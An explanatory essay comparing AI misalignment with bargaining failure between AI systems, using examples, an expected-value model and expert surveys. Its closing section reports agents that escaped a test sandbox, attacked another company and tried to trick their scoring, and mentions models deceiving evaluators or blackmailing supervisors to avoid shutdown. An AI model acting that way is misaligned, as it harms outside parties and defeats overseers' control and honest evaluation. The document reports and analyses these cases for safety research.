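# Bargaining failure between advanced AI systems and AI misalignment: how to compare their importance

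## What misalignment and bargaining failure are, and why their order is disputed

Misalignment and bargaining failure are two ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause very large losses. A misaligned system pursues goals that the people it works for did not want it to have. Bargaining failure occurs when two or more parties end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have agreed on, as when two states fight a war that leaves both poorer than a treaty would have.

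Researchers disagree about which problem is larger and about which should get the next grant or year of research. These are separate questions, because a large problem may already have plenty of people working on it, or nobody may know how to make progress on it.

### Alignment as a matter of motives

An AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, wants it to do, and misaligned if it is not. This definition comes from Paul Christiano. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) compares an aligned system to a human assistant trying their hardest to do what their employer wants. Such an assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or lack the skill to carry it out. Knowing the employer better would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned, because alignment in this sense describes only motives. On the podcast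 AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the field's standard example of misalignment, a system that wants the future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that some writers, especially earlier ones, also require an "aligned" system's actions to be good or beneficial. By that definition, two aligned systems could hardly devastate the world between them, because the devastation would show that they were not aligned. Bargaining failure would then not be a separate problem to compare with misalignment, so the comparison needs Christiano's narrow sense of "alignment".

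### Two systems, one resource

Suppose two AI systems act for different principals and have to divide a resource, say a mineral-rich territory. Each has bound itself to demand 60% of it and to fight for that share if the other refuses. The demands total 120% and neither system can back down, so they fight and destroy the resource. Both principals get nothing, although each would have preferred 40%.

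Other pairs of demands would have turned out differently:

| A demands | B demands | A gets | B gets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | Agreement |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Agreement |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Bargaining failure without conflict; a fifth goes to waste |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | Bargaining failure with conflict |

No other division gives both sides more than the 60/40 split, so it is not a bargaining failure, even if B's principal thinks it unfair. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-optimal and the set of all such outcomes the Pareto frontier. If both systems ask for only 40% and the remaining 20% is wasted, bargaining has failed without a fight, because a 50/50 split would have been better for both. Conflict is the destructive form of bargaining failure, such as war, sabotage, or carrying out a threat after its target has refused to give in.

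Neither system in the story has to be misaligned. Suppose A's principal thinks 60% is its fair share because its people found the deposit, and B's principal thinks 60% is its own fair share because it paid for the survey. Each wants its system to make the demand binding, since an opponent has every reason to press a negotiator who will give way. Both systems are trying to do what their principals want, even though the result wrecks what they were sent to get. Each principal took that risk because a less stubborn opponent would have seen the commitment and settled for 40%.

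Stefan Torges describes a similar case in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. One system makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of part of a territory, and the other, to avoid being exploited, has committed itself to reject anything below its own standard of fairness. If the two standards differ enough, war follows. Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came to the brink of total nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. He thinks both would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war. The crisis ended in a settlement, so it illustrates that shared horror at an outcome does not rule it out, but it does not show how often such bargaining would fail.

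A conflict is unendorsed if none of the principals would approve of it after reflection. The destruction of the territory is very likely unendorsed, because neither principal wanted a pair of commitments that left it with nothing. By contrast, when a government knowingly orders its AI systems into a war of conquest, the problem is what the humans want, and better-designed AI systems would not fix it.

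### One system and nobody to bargain with

If there is no B, A controls the whole territory and wants it for paperclips, which its principal never asked for. The principal again gets nothing, but no agreement has broken down. A has everything it wants, so no other outcome would have been better for both A and its principal. The loss therefore does not meet the definition of a bargaining failure and is purely a case of misalignment.

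In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger explain how a catastrophe of this kind could affect the whole human species. They call an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. Such a system need not be smarter than people at everything. It might outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, or persuade nations to cede control of their resources. It might also just copy itself and use up resources too fast for anyone to intervene, much as a virus can kill a far more complex host by getting past one defence, the immune system.

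The step from there to extinction depends on how little environmental change humans can survive. People need oxygen, liquid water, food they can digest, and temperatures and radiation levels within narrow bounds, while machines can work on the sea floor or on Mars. A system that reshaped the planet without regard for those human needs would probably violate one of them eventually, and Critch and Krueger compare humanity's odds to those of surviving on a randomly chosen planet. They do not estimate how likely people are to build such a system carelessly, and they leave open how much care would be enough. They also call a prepotent system "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive it, so their definition depends on the system's effects, whereas Christiano's depends on its motives.

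The two problems can occur together. A and B might both be misaligned and also demand 60% of the territory each. The humans would then have lost the territory before the fighting started.

### Where the question came from

Computer scientists have built and studied groups of interacting software agents since the 1970s. AI safety research, by contrast, developed mostly around the case of one AI system and, often implicitly, one human in charge of it. Between 2019 and 2020, researchers from overlapping circles wrote three documents about what that case leaves out.

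The Center on Long-Term Risk published Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2019. It is about how to avoid conflict between "transformative" AI systems, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much of it concerns credible commitments, which are promises and threats that others have good reason to believe. Clifton asked what such commitments might look like between AI systems, and whether anyone could design bargaining strategies for those systems that do not end in destruction.

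Critch and Krueger's ARCHES followed in June 2020 and sorted twenty-nine research directions by how many humans delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out. Intent alignment belongs to the simplest arrangement, with one human and one system, while the quarrel over the territory belongs to the most complicated, with several of each. Critch and Krueger looked beyond the simplest arrangement because they expected that once one person can delegate a kind of task to one AI system, many other people will soon do the same, and their systems will interact.

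In December 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues tried to found the field of cooperative AI with their paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They defined it as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, and they asked colleagues to keep it distinct from related ideas such as aligned AI. They named four capabilities that cooperation depends on: understanding the other party, communicating with it, making commitments, and building institutions. Any of the four might have saved the territory. A might have understood that B could not back down, or B might have told it so in time. The two could have committed to an even split before either committed to 60%, or an arbitrator whom both principals trusted could have divided the land. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that some cooperative skills are very close to coercive ones. Whatever makes A's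 promises believable will often make its threats believable too.

The most complete survey of the area so far, by Hammond and colleagues, divides the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. When the two copies acted as drivers with the shared goal of letting an ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

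In their scheme, conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap, and it covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier. It includes wars, lawsuits, and fishing fleets emptying a shared lake. One of their milder examples of how conflict might start is an AI assistant that makes a reservation at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. They acknowledge that most people use the word more narrowly. They use it for bargaining failure in general, including the row of the table in which nobody fights but a fifth of the territory goes to waste.

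The third kind, collusion, is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want. After many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places where two sellers shared the market. Because of collusion, AI systems that bargain well with each other are not always good for humans. Two misaligned systems that peacefully divided territory between themselves would have bargained successfully, but humans would be left with none of it.

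Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and greater capability might even make these problems worse. They deliberately left misalignment out of the report because it can arise with a single system. Their taxonomy therefore places bargaining failure among the risks that require several agents, but does not rank it against misalignment.

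### Who holds what

Christiano and Rohin Shah, the researcher behind the *Alignment Newsletter*, both put misalignment first. They regard a system's motives as the urgent part of the problem and the part that technical safety research should concentrate on. A capable system that really is trying to help could then assist with much of what remains. If that holds for bargaining too, aligned systems whose principals do not want a war would find a settlement for them. Allan Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Shah's published reason is simpler. In a comment on the preface to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, he judged that an AI system that does not care about people is both the more likely failure and the one that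 technical work can do more about.

Others hold that bargaining failure is a separate risk that alignment does not remove. Torges says this explicitly and adds that people cannot safely leave the problem for AI systems to solve. Tobias Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good bargaining is a skill distinct from intelligence, and that bargaining between intelligent agents can still fail because of incompatible commitments or different notions of fairness. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may produce disastrous outcomes. Critch and Krueger likewise doubt that safety methods built around a single overseer will be enough.

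These four verdicts are not independent, because Clifton is one of Hammond's co-authors, three of Dafoe's co-authors also signed the Hammond report, and a fourth supervised Baumann's thesis. Calling a risk separate also does not imply that it is larger. Critch and Krueger say they do not argue for any particular order of priority among their research directions.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives priority to conflict, for reasons that are as much moral as predictive. It aims to reduce "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale and could be worse than extinction. It believes that threats by powerful AI systems, or by humans with AI help, against people with altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It later named making AI systems more cooperative as one of the most promising remedies, and said this would be valuable to anyone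 who cares about the long-run future, even if they don't share its focus on suffering.

Shah accepts part of this. He wrote that the agenda makes sense for someone who thinks s-risks far outweigh extinction, because conflict and carried-out threats are the most plausible routes to s-risks he can see. For someone who thinks s-risks are worse than extinction, but not overwhelmingly so, he expected other safety research to achieve more. One reader objected that parts of the agenda, such as the question of when humans come to believe an AI system's commitments, matter on almost any moral view. Shah then added that the agenda could be quite important for strategy research, but he still would not recommend working on those parts.

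## Setting up the comparison

The size of a problem is its expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The value of more work on the problem depends on how much of that loss another grant or year of research would remove. Misalignment could therefore be a larger problem than bargaining failure but a worse use of the next researcher's time, or the reverse. Shah's case for putting misalignment first rested on both its likelihood and what technical work can do about it.

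Ageing shows that a larger problem may not be the best one to work on. According to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study its physical causes. Many scientists think those causes are very hard to do anything about, so a young biologist might do more good by working on a smaller disease.

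### From the size of a problem to the value of working on it

People who compare problems this way usually score importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the factors into ratios, which EA Forum's *ITN framework* lists as follows:

| Factor | Definition |
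|---|---|
| Importance | Good done per percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources per extra dollar |

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on one problem and $1 billion on another. An extra $1 million raises the first budget by 10% and the second by 0.1%, so the first problem scores a hundred times higher on neglectedness. But if the two problems were equally tractable and solving the second did a thousand times as much good, an extra dollar would still do more good on the second.

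MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that the neglect of a problem is a reason to work on it only if returns diminish. The usual importance, tractability and neglectedness framework works best when each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the counterexample of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard. The last load takes about as much work to haul away as the first, so it makes no difference how much someone has already removed. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which compares the progress from the next unit of work with the average progress per unit over the whole problem. *Against neglectedness* also argues that the usual framework gives neglectedness too much weight.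 Showing that few people work on bargaining between AI systems would therefore not be enough to decide where the next grant should go. That decision would also require evidence that early work on the problem is unusually productive.

### A model with two kinds of future

The following model illustrates the comparison and does not come from a published source. It classifies futures by whether their powerful AI systems are aligned and whether bargaining fails. A future counts as misaligned if at least one of its powerful systems is misaligned. An aligned future in which bargaining does not fail has a value of 1, and a worthless future has a value of 0.

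| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Chance that the future is misaligned |
| u | Value of a peaceful misaligned future |
| b_A, b_M | Chance of a serious bargaining failure in an aligned future and in a misaligned one |
| d_A, d_M | Value that such a failure destroys in each |

The expected value of the future is then

(1 − m)(1 − b_A·d_A) + m(u − b_M·d_M)

The left-hand part covers aligned futures, which have probability 1 − m and are worth 1 minus the expected loss from bargaining failure. The right-hand part covers misaligned futures in the same way, starting from a value of u instead of 1.

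In the conflict over the territory, two aligned systems destroyed everything they were fighting over, so d_A was 1. The lone system whose goal was to make paperclips left its principal with nothing, so u was 0. For someone who thinks some futures have negative value, u can be negative and d can be greater than 1.

The loss d_M includes only damage beyond what misalignment already causes. If two misaligned systems fight over land that humans have already lost for good, d_M may be zero.

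How serious a failure has to be before it counts is partly a matter of taste. Under Hammond and colleagues' broad definition of conflict, b would be close to 1 and the typical d very small. This matters little, because the model uses only the product of b and d. But that product will be too large if b includes every trivial squabble while d describes a world war.

Each b is the chance n that several systems hold comparable power, multiplied by the chance f that they then fail to agree. So b_A = n_A·f_A and b_M = n_M·f_M. A future with a single dominant system adds nothing to either b, even if that system would have bargained badly.

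### Which problem is larger

One way to compare the problems is to remove each in turn and see how much loss remains. Solving misalignment completely would make m equal 0 and the expected value 1 − b_A·d_A, leaving a loss of b_A·d_A. Solving bargaining completely instead would make both b's equal 0 and the expected value 1 − m(1 − u), leaving a loss of m(1 − u).

The larger problem is the one whose removal leaves less behind. Bargaining failure is therefore the larger problem when

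b_A·d_A > m(1 − u)

Conflict in misaligned futures does not appear in this test, even though it may be frequent and terrible. Solving misalignment removes it because no misaligned futures remain, and solving bargaining removes it because the misaligned systems settle. It therefore adds the same amount, m·b_M·d_M, to the gain from either solution:

Gain from solving misalignment = m(1 − u) + m·b_M·d_M − m·b_A·d_A

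Gain from solving bargaining = (1 − m)b_A·d_A + m·b_M·d_M

The upper line includes a subtraction because the systems in the rescued futures, though now aligned, can still fail to agree with one another. Setting the lower line greater than the upper one and cancelling the terms they share gives the test above.

So an argument that bargaining failure is the larger problem has to do more than describe how horrific a war between AI systems would be. If nearly all such wars would involve a misaligned system, b_A·d_A is close to zero, and misalignment is the larger problem unless it would do almost no harm in peacetime.

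### Where the next unit of work does more good

No single grant solves either problem. Suppose that a unit of alignment work lowers m by Δm. A unit of bargaining work lowers the expected loss from bargaining failure by Δ_A in aligned futures and by Δ_M in misaligned ones. Bargaining work does more good when

(1 − m)Δ_A + m·Δ_M > Δm(1 − u + b_M·d_M − b_A·d_A)

The bracket on the right is the average value of an aligned future minus the average value of a misaligned one. This is the average gain when alignment work turns a misaligned future into an aligned one.

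Conflict in misaligned futures no longer cancels out. The worse this conflict is, the more valuable it is to avoid a misaligned future, which favours alignment work. But there is also more harm for bargaining work to prevent. How much it could prevent depends on Δ_M, which might be large if researchers could keep even a misaligned system from becoming spiteful, and is zero if nobody can influence how a misaligned system bargains.

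If a unit of either kind of work solved the same share of its problem, say a thousandth, both gains in the previous section would shrink by the same factor and the two tests would agree. If the shares differ, the common term m·b_M·d_M can determine which problem should get the next grant. When that term is far larger than everything else in the two gains, solving either problem is worth about the same, so the grant should go wherever it solves the larger share, even if the size test favours the other problem.

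This test assumes that alignment work doesn't change the bargaining terms and that bargaining work doesn't change m. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) describes a case where the assumption fails. Some developers, hoping to prevent misalignment, forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule also stops the system from adopting a "surrogate goal" without approval. This is a new goal that a system gives its successor to draw threats away from what the system originally cared about. It is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks that a carefully worded exception would allow surrogate goals with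 minimal risk of misalignment. Because the case is hypothetical, it shows that such side effects are possible but not that they are large.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) has a formula that handles side effects like this. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

(change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × old value of the future without one) + (new chance × change in that value)

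Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse. The world would gain 1% of the future's value from the added safety and lose 5% from the lower quality, so it is better off without the government. An alignment rule that lowers m and raises b must likewise be judged on both effects.

### Where comparisons go wrong

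It is easy to count conflict between misaligned systems twice. Someone might estimate the loss from AI wars, then the loss from misaligned AI, and add them up, with every war between misaligned systems in both totals. The total expected loss has three parts that do not overlap:

(1 − m)b_A·d_A + m(1 − u) + m·b_M·d_M

The total loss includes losses from bargaining failures between aligned systems, losses from misalignment itself, and the extra damage when bargaining fails in a misaligned future. The extra damage occurs only when both problems are present, so assigning all of it to either one would bias the comparison. We can avoid assigning it by comparing the losses that would remain if only one of the problems were solved.

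Another mistake is to compare the whole of one problem with a single project on the other. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Fighting malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. A hand-picked project on spite in AI systems may likewise look better than "alignment", but it should be compared with the best available alignment project. We also can't tell from the size of misalignment as a whole how much the next alignment grant will achieve.

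A problem's definition also has to stay the same throughout the scoring. For example, if someone counts wars that governments deliberately start towards the size of bargaining failure, they must count diplomats and arms-control experts among the people already working on it.

Treating misalignment and bargaining failure as independent causes a subtler error. For example, a world might be equally likely to be calm or in an arms race. In the calm case, misalignment has a 20% chance and serious bargaining failure 10%; in the arms race, the chances are 80% and 50%. Alignment itself has no effect on how systems bargain. Bargaining then fails in 30% of all futures but only 18% of aligned ones, because most aligned futures come from the calm case. It fails in 42% of misaligned futures.

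The size test should use 30% for b_A, not 18%. Solving misalignment would also make the systems in the arms race aligned, and their high rate of bargaining failure would raise b_A. The simple derivation above doesn't account for this because it holds b_A fixed while m falls to zero.

Links of this kind are plausible in practice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that wars outside the great powers make loss of control over AI more likely. Time pressure and scarcity encourage combatants to field AI systems before they have been made safe, and states with crumbling institutions may hand intelligence work and decisions to AI. The hypothesis concerns human wars and applies only if the combatants can get highly capable systems. If conflict between AI systems had a similar effect, solving bargaining would also lower m, and the residual loss would be less than m(1 − u).

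Misalignment may cause conflict too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an AI system that loses nothing by attempting a takeover. A rational policymaker who expects the attempt will try to shut the system down first, so there is no stable peace between them. Peace can last only if the system would lose by fighting, as a properly aligned or sufficiently constrained system would, according to the paper. This suggests that b_M is higher than b_A when humans are still strong enough to be one of the parties. It is weaker evidence about wars between AI systems, because those systems would usually have something to lose by fighting.

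Futures in which an aligned system faces a misaligned one are easy to overlook, because the names of the two problems make it sound as if either all systems are aligned or none are. Suppose there are two powerful systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that both are misaligned is 1%, and the chance that exactly one is misaligned is 18%. Systems built by similar methods would probably share faults more often than independence implies, but futures with one aligned and one misaligned system could still make up much of m.

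A peaceful settlement in a mixed future may leave humans with part of what they wanted, so u is higher than it would be after a complete takeover. Humans therefore also have more to lose if bargaining fails, and a misaligned system can threaten things they care about. u, b_M and d_M have to be averages that include these futures. Someone who pictures only two paperclip-makers at war will probably set both u and d_M too low.

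### Published numbers

Nobody appears to have published a numerical comparison of misalignment and bargaining failure as defined here. Several works come close, but none of their figures can be used directly in either test.

An older poll of researchers, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, comes closest to this comparison. It was sent to 135 people, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three of the scenarios described misaligned systems taking control, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. Another scenario was war, which received a median of between 10% and 12.5%.

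The war scenario does not distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones, or wars that people want from wars that nobody would endorse, so the survey does not show that misalignment is four or five times as large a problem. The survey's organisers also warn that their scenarios were not fully exclusive. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent.

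*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates a cost of about $120 trillion if an AI system secretly prepares and releases a pandemic with a death rate like the Black Death's. It estimates about $5.5 trillion for an American-Chinese conflict that starts when an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. The lower figure averages two estimates for a conflict over Taiwan, both of which leave out the direct costs of fighting. The pandemic estimate is more than twenty times higher, but neither figure accounts for how likely the disaster is. The conflict also begins with an AI system's mistake, so it is a poor stand-in for bargaining failure between aligned systems.

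Economists have modelled misalignment without bargaining failure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a calculation of how high the chance of misalignment could be before society would do better without AI. It assumes that misaligned AI causes immediate extinction, a future worth 0, and that AI otherwise brings fast growth. In the terms used here, u and every b are 0.

An overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk sorts the risks differently. It classes an extinction-level war fought with aligned AI systems as "misuse" because the war results from human decisions rather than an AI system acting on its own. An estimate of total misuse risk would therefore combine wars that principals want with bargaining failures that none of them would endorse.

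In 2020, Critch published scores for areas of research rather than problems. He thought that risks involving many people and many AI systems were roughly the most important and neglected. Yet he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems to interact, only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He gave preference learning, which teaches one system what one person wants, 1 out of 10. He called all the scores entirely subjective, but they illustrate how someone can rate a problem highly and much of the related research poorly.

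Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni studied when technical work on AI conflict would make a difference. They expect people to disagree less about whether such work could help at all than about how likely and how large various conflicts are, how far systems must be aligned before anyone can influence their behaviour in a conflict, and how well particular projects work compared with alignment research. In the model, these last three are disagreements about b and d, about Δ_M, and about the size of Δ_A and Δ_M relative to Δm. The three researchers did not try to estimate these quantities, and they assumed without argument that the expected losses from conflict were high enough to be worth thinking about.

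## Estimating how likely misalignment is and how many systems will hold power

In the model, m is the chance that at least one powerful AI system is misaligned. Nobody seems to have polled experts on m. Pollsters ask about catastrophe instead, so anyone estimating m has to work out how much of the experts' estimated risk comes from misaligned systems. The risk of bargaining failure depends on another estimate, n, the chance that several systems hold comparable power.

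### What the surveys measure

The best-known survey is by the research group AI Impacts. In December 2024 the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and it got 1,580 suitable respondents. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. For the 2023 round, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

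The mean is higher because about a quarter of respondents answered 25% or more. Expected losses scale with probability, so the mean is the right figure for someone who wants every respondent to count equally.

Both figures depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Only about a tenth of the researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question, its mean was 50.5%. Wording matters even within one survey. AI Impacts' respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys.

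People also misquote the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave researchers' median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power.

Even when quoted correctly, the 10% figure isn't an estimate of misalignment alone, because the survey question doesn't specify a cause. A respondent might have been thinking of a plague that terrorists designed with an obedient AI system, or of a war between aligned systems. The war would be a bargaining failure, so attributing the whole 10% to misalignment would count some of the risk of bargaining failure as risk of misalignment.

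Many researchers have causes other than misalignment in mind. In a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named economic and political effects, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Misalignment ranked below both. In the AI Impacts survey, 46% were seriously concerned about powerful AI with the wrong goals, while around 70% were seriously concerned about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, but they are a reason not to assume that "AI catastrophe" mostly means misalignment.

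"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. Their examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A financial crash could meet that standard but hardly affect the long-run future.

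The widest disagreement appears in a Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI discuss it for eight weeks. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with good track records, finished with a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, finished with a median of 20%. Neither group had changed its estimate much, although each could summarise the other's arguments well.

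Much of that gap was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including large falls in population or well-being, the median forecast was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. The model has no end date, so a forecast that stops at 2100 is too short for someone who cares about the whole future. However, the longer forecast also includes more harms unrelated to misalignment.

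### From a catastrophe figure to a value for m

Suppose someone expects an AI catastrophe with probability C and thinks that misaligned systems would cause a share s of such catastrophes. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth 0, and misaligned futures without one lose nothing, then the expected loss from misalignment itself is

m(1 − u) = s × C

The older researcher poll in the previous section suggests 50% as a starting point for s. The table shows the resulting loss for three values of C.

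| Chance of AI catastrophe | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (skeptics, by 2100) | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 10% (AI Impacts median) | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 20% (concerned group, by 2100) | 5% | 10% | 15% |

These numbers are rough, since C and s come from different people. They are also somewhat too high if some of the catastrophes would be wars that misaligned systems could have avoided by settling. Still, the choice of C matters far more than the choice of s.

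To calculate m, we also need u, the value of a peaceful misaligned future. With a loss of 5%, m is 5% if misaligned futures are worthless, 10% if they keep half their value on average, and 50% if they keep nine tenths. The test of which problem is larger has the same result in all three cases. The result of the test for the next grant may differ, because m also determines how often bargaining work would have to succeed with misaligned systems.

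### Why misaligned systems might seek power

People who expect u to be low usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and a system whose goal is to save whales would both do better if they had more money and computers and nobody could switch them off. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such things.

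Joe Carlsmith built a six-step argument on this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out before criticising it. By 2070, the argument goes:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
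4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Steps 1 to 3 bear on m and steps 4 to 6 on u. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 26%. At 60% a step, it falls below 5%. Small differences of opinion about each step therefore lead to a large difference in the probability of the conclusion.

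Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. A catastrophe also requires the system to pursue so much power, with so little regard for the consequences, that its success would permanently disempower humanity.

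Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One agent, whose reward depended on seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were very simple systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would behave when its reward depends on doing something else.

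Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They defined the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and the average is taken over the different rewards the agent might turn out to have. Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states.

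For example, an agent might be able to either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it chooses. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. A patient agent goes to the state worth 3. That state is shutdown in only two of the six assignments, so four of the six possible agents avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. If Dreamland replaces shutdown and has ten states, the best of the twelve states lies in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. The same reasoning now predicts that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay there for ever. Either that prediction is right and developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or it is wrong and counting possible goals is weak evidence about the goals that training actually produces. Disempowering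 humanity also goes far beyond avoiding shutdown.

This is a good objection to the proof, but it does not show that advanced systems will have safe goals. It also bears mainly on u. Thorstad points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, and he would not be surprised by such misalignment. If such systems count as misaligned, m and u could both be close to 1. It would be a mistake to estimate m from mild cases like this one and u from the paperclip-maker.

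### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test were unaware of this. OpenAI then invited the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring.

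This looks like misalignment in Christiano's sense, because the agents pursued a high score rather than the honest performance OpenAI wanted to measure. They resemble the agent with the bucket on its head, but they were far more capable and broke into a real company. Their behavior is also a small example of instrumental convergence, since access to another company's computers became useful for getting a high score. A modern language model could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. Hundreds of agents did it anyway, which makes GPT-4o's answer less reassuring.

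The incident is much weaker evidence that more capable systems will want lasting power. The motive that METR and Redwood found was limited to the test. The 700 agents also can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because they came from one developer and were working together. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and TVW mentions simulations in which models tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown. Such simulations can show what a model is capable of doing under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

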